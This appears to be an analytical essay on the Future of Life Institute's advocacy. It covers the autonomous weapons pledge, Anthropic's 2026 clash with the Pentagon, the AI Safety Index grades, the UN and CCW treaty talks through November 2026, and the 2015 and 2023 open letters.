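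Suleyman left Google in 2022 and has headed Microsoft AI since 2024. Microsoft, a large military supplier, never signed the pledge. In April 2025 an employee interrupted one of his speeches to protest against the company's sales to the Israeli military. Suleyman doesn't run those sales, and cloud services are not in themselves autonomous weapons, so he too has probably kept to the wording of the pledge.

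Musk's record comes closest to a breach, though most of his companies' military work falls outside the pledge. SpaceX launches satellites for the Pentagon, and Ukraine's forces depend on its Starlink internet service. In 2023 SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, saying it had never meant the service to be a weapon. In July 2025 his AI company xAI, like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for general-purpose models.

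In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest with a $100 million prize to build software that turns spoken orders into the movements of a drone swarm. Musk promised in 2018 not to take part in developing autonomous weapons. Entering the contest would count as doing so if the drones select and attack targets on their own, but not if a person approves each target. The public descriptions don't make clear which is the case, and FLI has no process that would oblige Musk to disclose it.

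Signers can drift from the pledge's aims without breaking its terms. Rick Smith, a lesser-known signer, is the chief executive of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In 2022 Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser to stop school shootings. Most of its ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. The drone was to have a human operator and a weapon designed not to kill, either of which put it outside the pledge, but an armed drone in a school corridor is close to the attack on students in *Slaughterbots*.

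In 2014, four years before the pledge, Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, announced that it would not make "killer robots", even though it had military customers and expected to lose business. It later signed the pledge, which matched its existing policy. No signer is publicly known to have turned down a contract because of the pledge, although such a refusal might never become public.

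The simplest reading of this record is that the pledge attracted people who had no plans to build autonomous weapons and did little to restrain them when circumstances changed. Judged by the same standards as FLI's other tactics, it drew attention but had little effect on behavior.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The hardest test of a company's limits on autonomous weapons involved Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models. Anthropic is not on FLI's list of organisations that signed the pledge, and none of its founders appears to have signed as an individual. It set its limits in its own contracts, which allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, including on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

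In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Officials said they had no plans for the two uses in dispute, that law and military policy already governed both, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

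Amodei's position was narrower than FLI's 2018 pledge, whose signers hold that a machine should never make the decision to kill. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but objected that current models were too unreliable to be trusted with them. He had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability. A signer of the pledge could hardly have made that offer, since the research would help develop the weapons.

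Yet Anthropic accepted serious consequences to keep its narrower limit, and no signer of the pledge is known to have done anything comparable. Several things may explain the difference. Anthropic's limit was in a contract, so the government had to ask for its removal and the company had to answer. The limit was also specific enough that both sides knew what giving way would mean. And Anthropic had built its reputation with customers and staff on caution, so giving way would have harmed the company too.

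The dispute also shows that one company's refusal can achieve little when the military can replace a supplier in a day. Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful uses" standard that Anthropic had rejected and relied on existing law and policy to set the limits. xAI had already accepted that standard. The pledge called for laws as well as promises in anticipation of this difficulty.

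Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case went on. Jeff Dean was among several dozen Google and OpenAI employees who, in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a court filing. He is one of the few prominent signers who later acted publicly in line with the pledge, though there's no sign that he did so because of it.

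### Grading companies in the AI Safety Index

FLI could not easily have adapted the 2018 pledge to frontier AI. DeepMind could renounce autonomous weapons because it didn't sell any, but a company that exists to build frontier AI can't promise not to build it. The companies had also begun to make their own promises in safety frameworks, which set out what they would do if a model became dangerous. FLI therefore relies on the AI Safety Index for these developers, a report card that outside experts fill in and no company has to sign.

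The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies. Others followed in July and December 2025, and the current one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers nine. FLI gathers evidence from published material, such as research papers, test results and the documents companies release with their models. It also surveys the companies about matters they seldom publish, such as protection for whistleblowers. It organises the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers read the evidence and grade each company in each domain against an absolute standard, so in principle all nine could get an A. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

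The domains cover a company's testing for dangerous abilities (risk assessment), the harm its products do now, its safety framework, its plans for keeping control of far more capable systems (existential safety), its governance, and its openness. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary gives these results:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
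|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
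| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because it scored 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. The overall scores are close to a plain average of the six domains, so the domain closest to FLI's central worry counts for only about a sixth. Anthropic can therefore lead the table despite a D+ for its plans to control the systems it is trying to build. The grading also favours companies that publish a lot, because they earn marks for openness and what they publish supplies much of the evidence for the other domains. The grades rate companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that they don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

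FLI calls the panel independent, and none of its seven reviewers works for a company the panel grades, but several have ties to FLI. Stuart Russell wrote the first treatment for *Slaughterbots*, and he and two other reviewers, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, signed the 2018 pledge. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an FLI grantee. A panel more sympathetic to the companies might have graded higher. The individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't see how far the seven disagreed.

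The Index also covers military uses of AI, the concern behind the earlier pledge. The 2026 edition lists the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. FLI recommends stronger safeguards on military use.

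### Whether the grades changed anything

The Index gets press coverage. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, joked that the December 2025 edition was a report card no company would want on its fridge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) led with the finding that the companies fell "far short of emerging global standards". Grades give reporters a ranking and a reason to return to the subject twice a year, which a pledge can't do after its launch. A company that ignores a C may still dislike ranking below a competitor, and FLI plays on this rivalry. It titled its announcement of the July 2025 edition *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

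The companies' public answers have mostly been brief. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that the review had missed part of its safety work. In December it told Reuters that it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable. xAI sent Reuters the reply "Legacy media lies", apparently automatically.

Some practices improved between editions. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs. But FLI notes that this happened as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so companies required by law to publish a framework may not have been responding to their grades. Meta's grade rose only from D to D+, and its ranking improved partly because some of the companies above it fell.

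The clearest change in conduct was a retreat by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Some did so by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had put anything durable in its place. These promises had the same weakness as the 2018 pledge, since each company wrote its own terms and could change them when they became inconvenient.

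The Index did not prevent the retreat, and its overall grades barely reflected it. Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its safety framework, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The reviewers objected, calling such changes a "moving goalpost", and FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change.

FLI's entry for each company lists changes that FLI says would raise the company's score with modest effort. OpenAI's includes ending its leaders' power to overrule internal safety advisers, and Google DeepMind's includes naming an executive risk officer. If a company made such a change soon after a poor grade, with no law requiring it and no scandal prompting it, that would be good evidence that the grade influenced the decision. No company is publicly known to have done this so far.

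## The push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

FLI used its letter, films and pledge on autonomous weapons to press governments for a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or a new CCW protocol. After more than a decade of talks, no such instrument exists. Governments have a shared description of the weapons, a list of things that rules might cover, and a mandate to turn the list into some kind of instrument by 2028, but they have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

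### Expert talks and the failure of 2021

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts at their Fifth Review Conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group first met in November 2017, the week FLI released *Slaughterbots*.

When the experts met in August 2018, 26 countries backed a complete ban, by Stop Killer Robots' count. Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* reported that the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham, named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations. The experts recommended more non-binding talks.

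Review Conferences are held only every five years, so the sixth, in December 2021, was an important chance to open negotiations. Kahn (2021) listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents, and The Japan Times (2021) added Japan. The conference told the experts to continue their work and to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In its closing statement, the ICRC (2021) called this a missed opportunity, though it thought most states were now ready to renounce the weapons that posed unacceptable risks.

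A few months later Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty ban. Support for a ban had barely grown since 2018, a period that included FLI's pledge and its second film. The number of supporters later rose above 120, but by then campaigners were asking for something easier to accept, a two-tier treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### The General Assembly and the 2026 deadline

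In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly took up the subject within weeks. It decides by majority and includes countries that never joined the CCW. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | States in favour | What the resolution asked for or set up |
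|---|---|---|
| November 2023, First Committee | 164 | Urgent attention to the risks |
| 2 December 2024, full Assembly | 166 (3 against, 15 abstentions) | Talks in New York in May 2025 |
| 6 November 2025, First Committee | 156 (5 against, 8 abstentions) | Completion of the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

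The number in favour hardly changed over three years, while the request grew more demanding, though not steadily. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called that year's resolution a "modest approach" because it did not call for negotiations or mandate further informal consultations like those held in New York that May. The New York talks had drawn officials from 96 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), which also named Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the three opponents in the 2024 vote.

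A vote for one of these resolutions doesn't necessarily show support for a treaty. Even the 2026 text, as the Red Cross described it, called for negotiating "an instrument", which could also mean a voluntary document. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 130. By September 2026, only 76 states were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, and 70 of them belonged to the CCW and so had a say in Geneva.

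In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the experts until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's legal nature. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots interpreted the long mandate as reflecting a hope of keeping the General Assembly from developing its own process. The mandate used up nearly all the time left before Guterres's 2026 deadline. In March 2026 the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts, Robert in den Bosch, conceded that states would realistically miss that deadline (Al-Monitor, 2026).

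### The text of September 2026

In den Bosch had worked since 2024 from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as states proposed changes. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. He presented it the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes an automatic transcript of the session.

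The text, which is not binding, describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system, which states had failed to agree on for years. It affirms that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and it requires human judgment and control so that their users comply with that law. It also includes measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

Several provisions were cut in the last week. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reported that the two delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed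 a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained to the preparatory committee about fundamental last-minute changes. The American delegate praised the outcome and suggested that the experts needed several more years.

The cuts weakened the parts most relevant to FLI's argument. In 2017, Russell argued for a treaty on the grounds that it could stop mass production even if hobbyists built a few weapons at home. A protocol based on the September text would mostly govern how armies use autonomous weapons and would do little to restrict their manufacture, although some of its risk measures apply at other stages of a weapon's life. Stop Killer Robots had already warned in August that the draft did not address weapons that target people. FLI had called for a ban on those weapons in its 2021 film.

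### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a one-year mandate. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Russia had told the September session that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

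The talks ran through the last night and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had stalled from the first day and not acted in good faith, while the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian's account in Romanian, adds that Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-member states.

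The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol or a set of guidelines. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to a Yeni Şafak report citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. "Elaborate" had already appeared in the mandate five years earlier, in 2021, but there it applied to "possible measures" rather than an instrument.

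Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 states favoured binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Reports disagree about some other states, including France and Germany. An NPR report carried by WGCU listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's version of the Guardian's report placed them among the powers arguing for a non-binding agreement, alongside Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France, at least, had taken a position consistent with both accounts. In September it told the preparatory committee that the new mandate could be one for negotiations, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus.

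Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. She told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reported. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity and regretted its failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

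Tegmark was harsher, saying that states had agreed it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons "enable atrocities". The Associated Press reported his reaction from Geneva in a story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). His count is right if it starts in 2013, when the CCW put the subject on its agenda.

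Tegmark's remark leaves out a change in the mandate, which now requires the experts to produce an instrument, as their earlier mandates did not. But the Red Cross's assessment fits the mandate better than Nakamitsu's does. Any state that objected to binding rules in November can object again when the experts recommend the instrument's legal nature, and can weaken its contents in the meantime. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but the conference could not agree to begin negotiating one.

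### FLI's part in the diplomacy

In August 2018, an FLI speaker addressed delegates to the CCW. The speaker read out an appeal on behalf of nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, added one from 137 heads of companies, and told the delegates about the pledge. The speaker also offered technical help with the disputed questions of how to define the weapons and what human control means (Future of Life Institute, *2018 Statement to United Nations on Behalf of LAWS Open Letter Signatories*, 2018).

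In the statement, FLI used the signatures to tell delegates that many of the people who understood the technology didn't want to build these weapons. This went beyond the argument a humanitarian group could make that the weapons were wrong. FLI also compared AI researchers to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. The meeting still reached no conclusions, as FLI noted when it published the text.

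The Future of Life Institute (2024) issued a short guide for diplomats, warning that autonomous weapons were unpredictable and open to cyberattack. The guide set out the two-tier treaty, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit when and where the rest could be used. It also directed readers to FLI's website Autonomous Weapons Watch. FLI had moved closer to the rest of the campaign since 2018, when it asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but did not mention regulating others.

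FLI also supplies journalists with information. A Reuters story on the New York talks, which KSL ran as *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, cited FLI's tracking of weapons already in use. Around the 2026 conference, Anna Hehir, FLI's specialist in military AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups could easily buy or even build autonomous weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) quoted her alongside Human Rights Watch. Beyond its press work, FLI co-sponsored the New York forum that autumn, which brought ministers together to call for negotiations.

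Other organisations and governments moved the process forward. Austria tabled the 2025 resolution with about 30 co-sponsors. The Red Cross and Guterres set the deadline, and seven governments wrote the November proposal. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, credits Brazil, Ireland and Norway with leading the effort to start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots tracks states' positions and advises states on procedure. It also held a side event with Austria during the New York talks, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A conference in Vienna in April 2024 drew more than 1,000 people from 144 countries and international organisations, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

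Some of FLI's language resembles what states later adopted. In its 2018 statement, FLI warned of an arms race and of weapons reaching terrorists through the black market, and the 2025 resolution expressed concern about an arms race and about proliferation to "non-State actors". But other campaigners and UN bodies have issued the same warnings, and no draft or negotiator's account traces the wording to FLI. FLI probably gave the campaign scientific authority and publicity, but the diplomacy would probably have reached roughly the same point without FLI.

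### The veto and the value of the weapons

The consensus rule let a minority stop a mandate that most states wanted, but members agreed under the same rule to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Armies probably had much less to lose from that ban than they would from giving up autonomy in drones.

Governments that resist new rules are fairly open about the benefits they see in autonomous weapons. Russia told the September session that the weapons had large advantages and could reduce the harm done in war. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that they might endanger civilians less than conventional weapons do, and that the department was not convinced existing law fell short. India warned against stigmatising new technology.

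The war in Ukraine has made the military value of autonomy easier to see. According to Mother Jones, many drones there switch to AI control for the last 500 metres of their approach, which can get them past jamming. In Sudan, drones caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026, and some of those drones were semi-autonomous.

These figures do not show that machines are choosing whom to kill on a large scale. A drone falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon if an operator selects the target and the software only completes the approach. The Associated Press reported activists' claims that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflicts, but added that they had not been widely deployed. WGCU described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling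 to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Tegmark's claim that the robots "are already here" is therefore plausible, but the evidence that autonomous functions have spread is much stronger than the evidence that fully autonomous killing has.

The CCW would probably have opened treaty negotiations in November if it voted by majority, so its consensus rule is the main reason they did not start. The rule explains less about why states keep developing the weapons, which they do mainly for their military value. The United States, Russia and Israel are among the states with the most to gain from the weapons, and they could refuse to join a treaty that the majority adopted.

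Supporters have also been reluctant to use the votes they have. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned the September session against moving the talks out of the CCW, because it brings all the relevant states together. According to RBC-Ukraine, a European diplomat told the Guardian that there had been no real political will to regulate the weapons as urgently as needed.

### Negotiating without consensus

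The CCW itself provides one way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots explained before the conference that Article 8 of the convention allows any state to propose in writing to negotiate a protocol. The UN secretary-general then asks all 128 parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference meets, open to non-members as well. Panama raised this option in September.

Seventy parties had already expressed support for negotiations, which on paper is enough votes. But some may have meant negotiations that the major powers would attend, and would hesitate to sign a letter forcing talks to start. Article 8 also removes only the veto over starting negotiations. Once the conference met, its members would have to decide how to adopt a protocol, and opponents could again demand consensus.

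States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners urged after the 2021 failure. UNA-UK considered an outside process the only way to make substantive progress. Countries frustrated by slow talks on landmines had already negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the UN process in the 1990s, and others had banned cluster munitions by a separate treaty in 2008. According to the Guardian, the CCW adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years.

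The landmine treaty gives the best reason to think that a treaty without the great powers can still affect them. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. Other pressures may have contributed, including changes in how American forces fight, but this is the kind of change in conduct that campaigners hope for.

More recent events support the sceptics. Several European countries that gave up landmines when they felt safe have withdrawn from the treaty banning them because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous drones would face the same pressure from the start, because states would be asked to renounce them while a neighbour was using similar weapons in a war.

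Checking compliance would be harder as well. An inspector can count mines in a depot and watch engineers destroy them, but two drones with the same hardware may differ in their software, and an army could make one autonomous with an update. FLI's later proposals for an agreement on superintelligence face the same difficulty. An outside treaty could still set a standard for the hundred or so states that want one and make it awkward for companies based there to supply the others. It would do least to restrain Russia, the United States and Israel, whose objections are the reason for seeking an outside treaty.

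## Open letters from experts, 2015 to 2023

In 2018, an FLI speaker addressed the UN on behalf of nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter three years earlier. In its first open letter, in January 2015, FLI asked for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, which few people in the field could object to. It asked for much more in its two best-known letters, on autonomous weapons in July 2015 and on a pause in AI training in March 2023.

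### What the two letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has four paragraphs and one demand. The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is longer, cites research in footnotes and adds a list of policies for governments.

| | July 2015 | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | None named, though readers took it to be the UN | "All AI labs", with governments as the fallback |
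| Demand | A ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" | An immediate pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Danger | An arms race in cheap weapons that reach terrorists and dictators | Propaganda, lost jobs, and loss of control to nonhuman minds |
| Historical comparison | Scientists who supported treaties against chemical, biological and other weapons | Limits on human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics |
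| Launch | A research conference in Buenos Aires | Online, under a press embargo that failed |
| Famous signers | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Noam Chomsky | Musk, Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari |
| Signatures in the first days | Over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 others | Over 1,100, then over 1,800 |
| Signatures on FLI's page later | 34,378 | 31,810 |

Stuart Russell had the idea for the autonomous weapons letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Signers thought the technology was years away, not decades, and predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these need no rare or expensive materials, so every major army could mass-produce them and they would eventually reach the black market. Their definition of autonomous weapons excluded cruise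 missiles and remotely piloted drones.

The comparison with chemists and biologists, which FLI repeated to the UN in 2018, gave the signers a precedent and let AI researchers speak about their own work. According to the letter, most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and feared that colleagues who did would provoke a public backlash against the field.

*Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, described the open letter as addressed to the United Nations. Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along". Diplomats were the most important readers because only states could agree to a ban, but launching the letter at a research conference also brought it to the people whose signatures made it influential.

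Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) gives the early count in the table. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduced the letter when it had 15,178 signatures, including 2,274 from AI and robotics researchers. A copy kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers. Researchers made up 13 to 15 percent of the signers in each count, so about six in seven signers came from outside the field.

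In 2023 signers asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, and develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent auditors would enforce. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. They quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might become important "at some point" and said that point had come.

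The pause letter's historical comparisons were weaker. A footnote lists technologies on which society had "hit pause", among them eugenics, which did enormous harm before anyone stopped it. DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, objected that the footnote described eugenics as only potentially catastrophic. A few days after the letter, FLI offered a better precedent in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Scientists in the 1970s had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in 1975. But most of those scientists worked in universities, whereas the AI laboratories of 2023 were companies competing for customers.

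### From a class of weapons to a level of capability

FLI changed nearly everything between the 2015 and 2023 letters except the argument about races. In 2015 signers warned that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". In 2023 they described laboratories caught in a race that none of them controlled. A competitor in such a race may want everyone to stop but be unwilling to risk stopping alone, so the appeal has to reach all competitors at once.

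The 2015 letter identified weapons by what they do, however crude they might be. The pause letter instead set a limit on a model's abilities, regardless of its use. It would have ruled out a model above that limit even if its maker meant it for tutoring schoolchildren, because signers feared what such a system might be able to do.

A six-month pause sounds modest compared with the weapons ban, which would have been permanent, and FLI stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. But the pause letter also says that companies should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. FLI had put a short, concrete request ahead of one with no time limit, and in 2025 it made a condition of the second kind its main demand.

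FLI turned to the laboratories first because, as it explained in the FAQs, only "a very small pool of actors" could train such models. The laboratories could also act at once, whereas states had been discussing autonomous weapons for years. FLI believed that the companies would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. In the letter, FLI called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly, but it did not specify which governments or through what forum.

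The change of addressee also changed the value of an expert's signature. AI researchers who signed in 2015 were mostly renouncing work they didn't want to do, while those who signed in 2023 were asking a few colleagues to stop the work those colleagues most wanted to do. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind did not sign the pause letter, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) had singled out his signature when it welcomed the weapons letter. Two months later he and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a one-sentence warning about extinction risk (Goudarzi, 2023), but it did not ask them to stop anything.

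### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. GPT-4 was hard to use as a benchmark because OpenAI had not disclosed how large the model was or how much computation it had used for training. Rivals could compare their models with it only by running tests, which require a model that already exists, while a pause on training has to apply before then. Test results can also conflict, since a model may write better code than GPT-4 but do worse on legal questions.

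FLI suggested using a training run's total computation as a proxy. A developer can estimate this beforehand by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Ten thousand chips that each perform 100 trillion useful operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. A regulator could set a limit in operations, but FLI didn't propose a number. In the same FAQs, it also described the pause as covering models "larger" than GPT-4, which is a different measure because a model's size is the number of adjustable values in it.

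Computation also becomes a worse proxy as methods improve. If researchers find a way to reach GPT-4's ability with half the computation, a company can overtake GPT-4 and stay under a limit based on GPT-4's training run. A company can also keep improving a finished model through further training.

Signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", but they didn't explain how anyone would verify it. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running existing models for customers. Inspectors would have needed access to the companies' records or chips. Tracking large computing facilities, which the letter also proposed, might eventually have provided that access but was unlikely to do so within six months.

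If OpenAI had announced a pause in April, outsiders couldn't have told it from the company's ordinary schedule. An early version of the letter stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, but Altman replied that month that it was not and "won't for some time". He also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

### Authority, fame and motive

Letters like these need researchers for authority and celebrities for press coverage. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay published in Scientific American a week after the weapons letter, introduced the letter by naming Hawking, Musk, Wozniak, Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as signatories. Diplomats give little weight to a linguist's opinion of what drones can do, so the letter also needed signatories such as the 14 current and former presidents of AI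 and robotics organisations who signed it.

FLI's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Russell, Bengio and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Mila, his institute in Montreal, publicised his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Hundreds of other researchers and people in industry saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign. Most of them received little public attention. Kahn (2023), for example, began his report in Fortune with Musk and Wozniak.

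Famous signers also give opponents someone to attack. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis accepted several of the letter's warnings but argued that the pause would mainly hold back OpenAI, which had the strongest model, while other companies caught up. Some of those companies employed signers, including Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture.

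The charge fits Musk best. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) reports that, according to a Nevada filing, X.AI Corporation was founded on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the pause letter, and listed Musk as a director. He had also bought thousands of the expensive processors used to train AI, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". FLI argued in its FAQs that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up.

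Musk could sincerely have wanted everyone to pause while preparing to compete if they didn't. But a company that had trained nothing had little to lose from a pause, since it could spend the six months hiring staff, buying chips and training models up to GPT-4's level. His signature is poor evidence that he would have accepted a limit on himself. It has no bearing on whether the risks are real, and a wish to hold back OpenAI can hardly explain why more than 1,500 professors signed, by FLI's count. DAIR was suspicious of academics too, and described those enjoying the "AI summer" as largely dependent on Silicon Valley's money.

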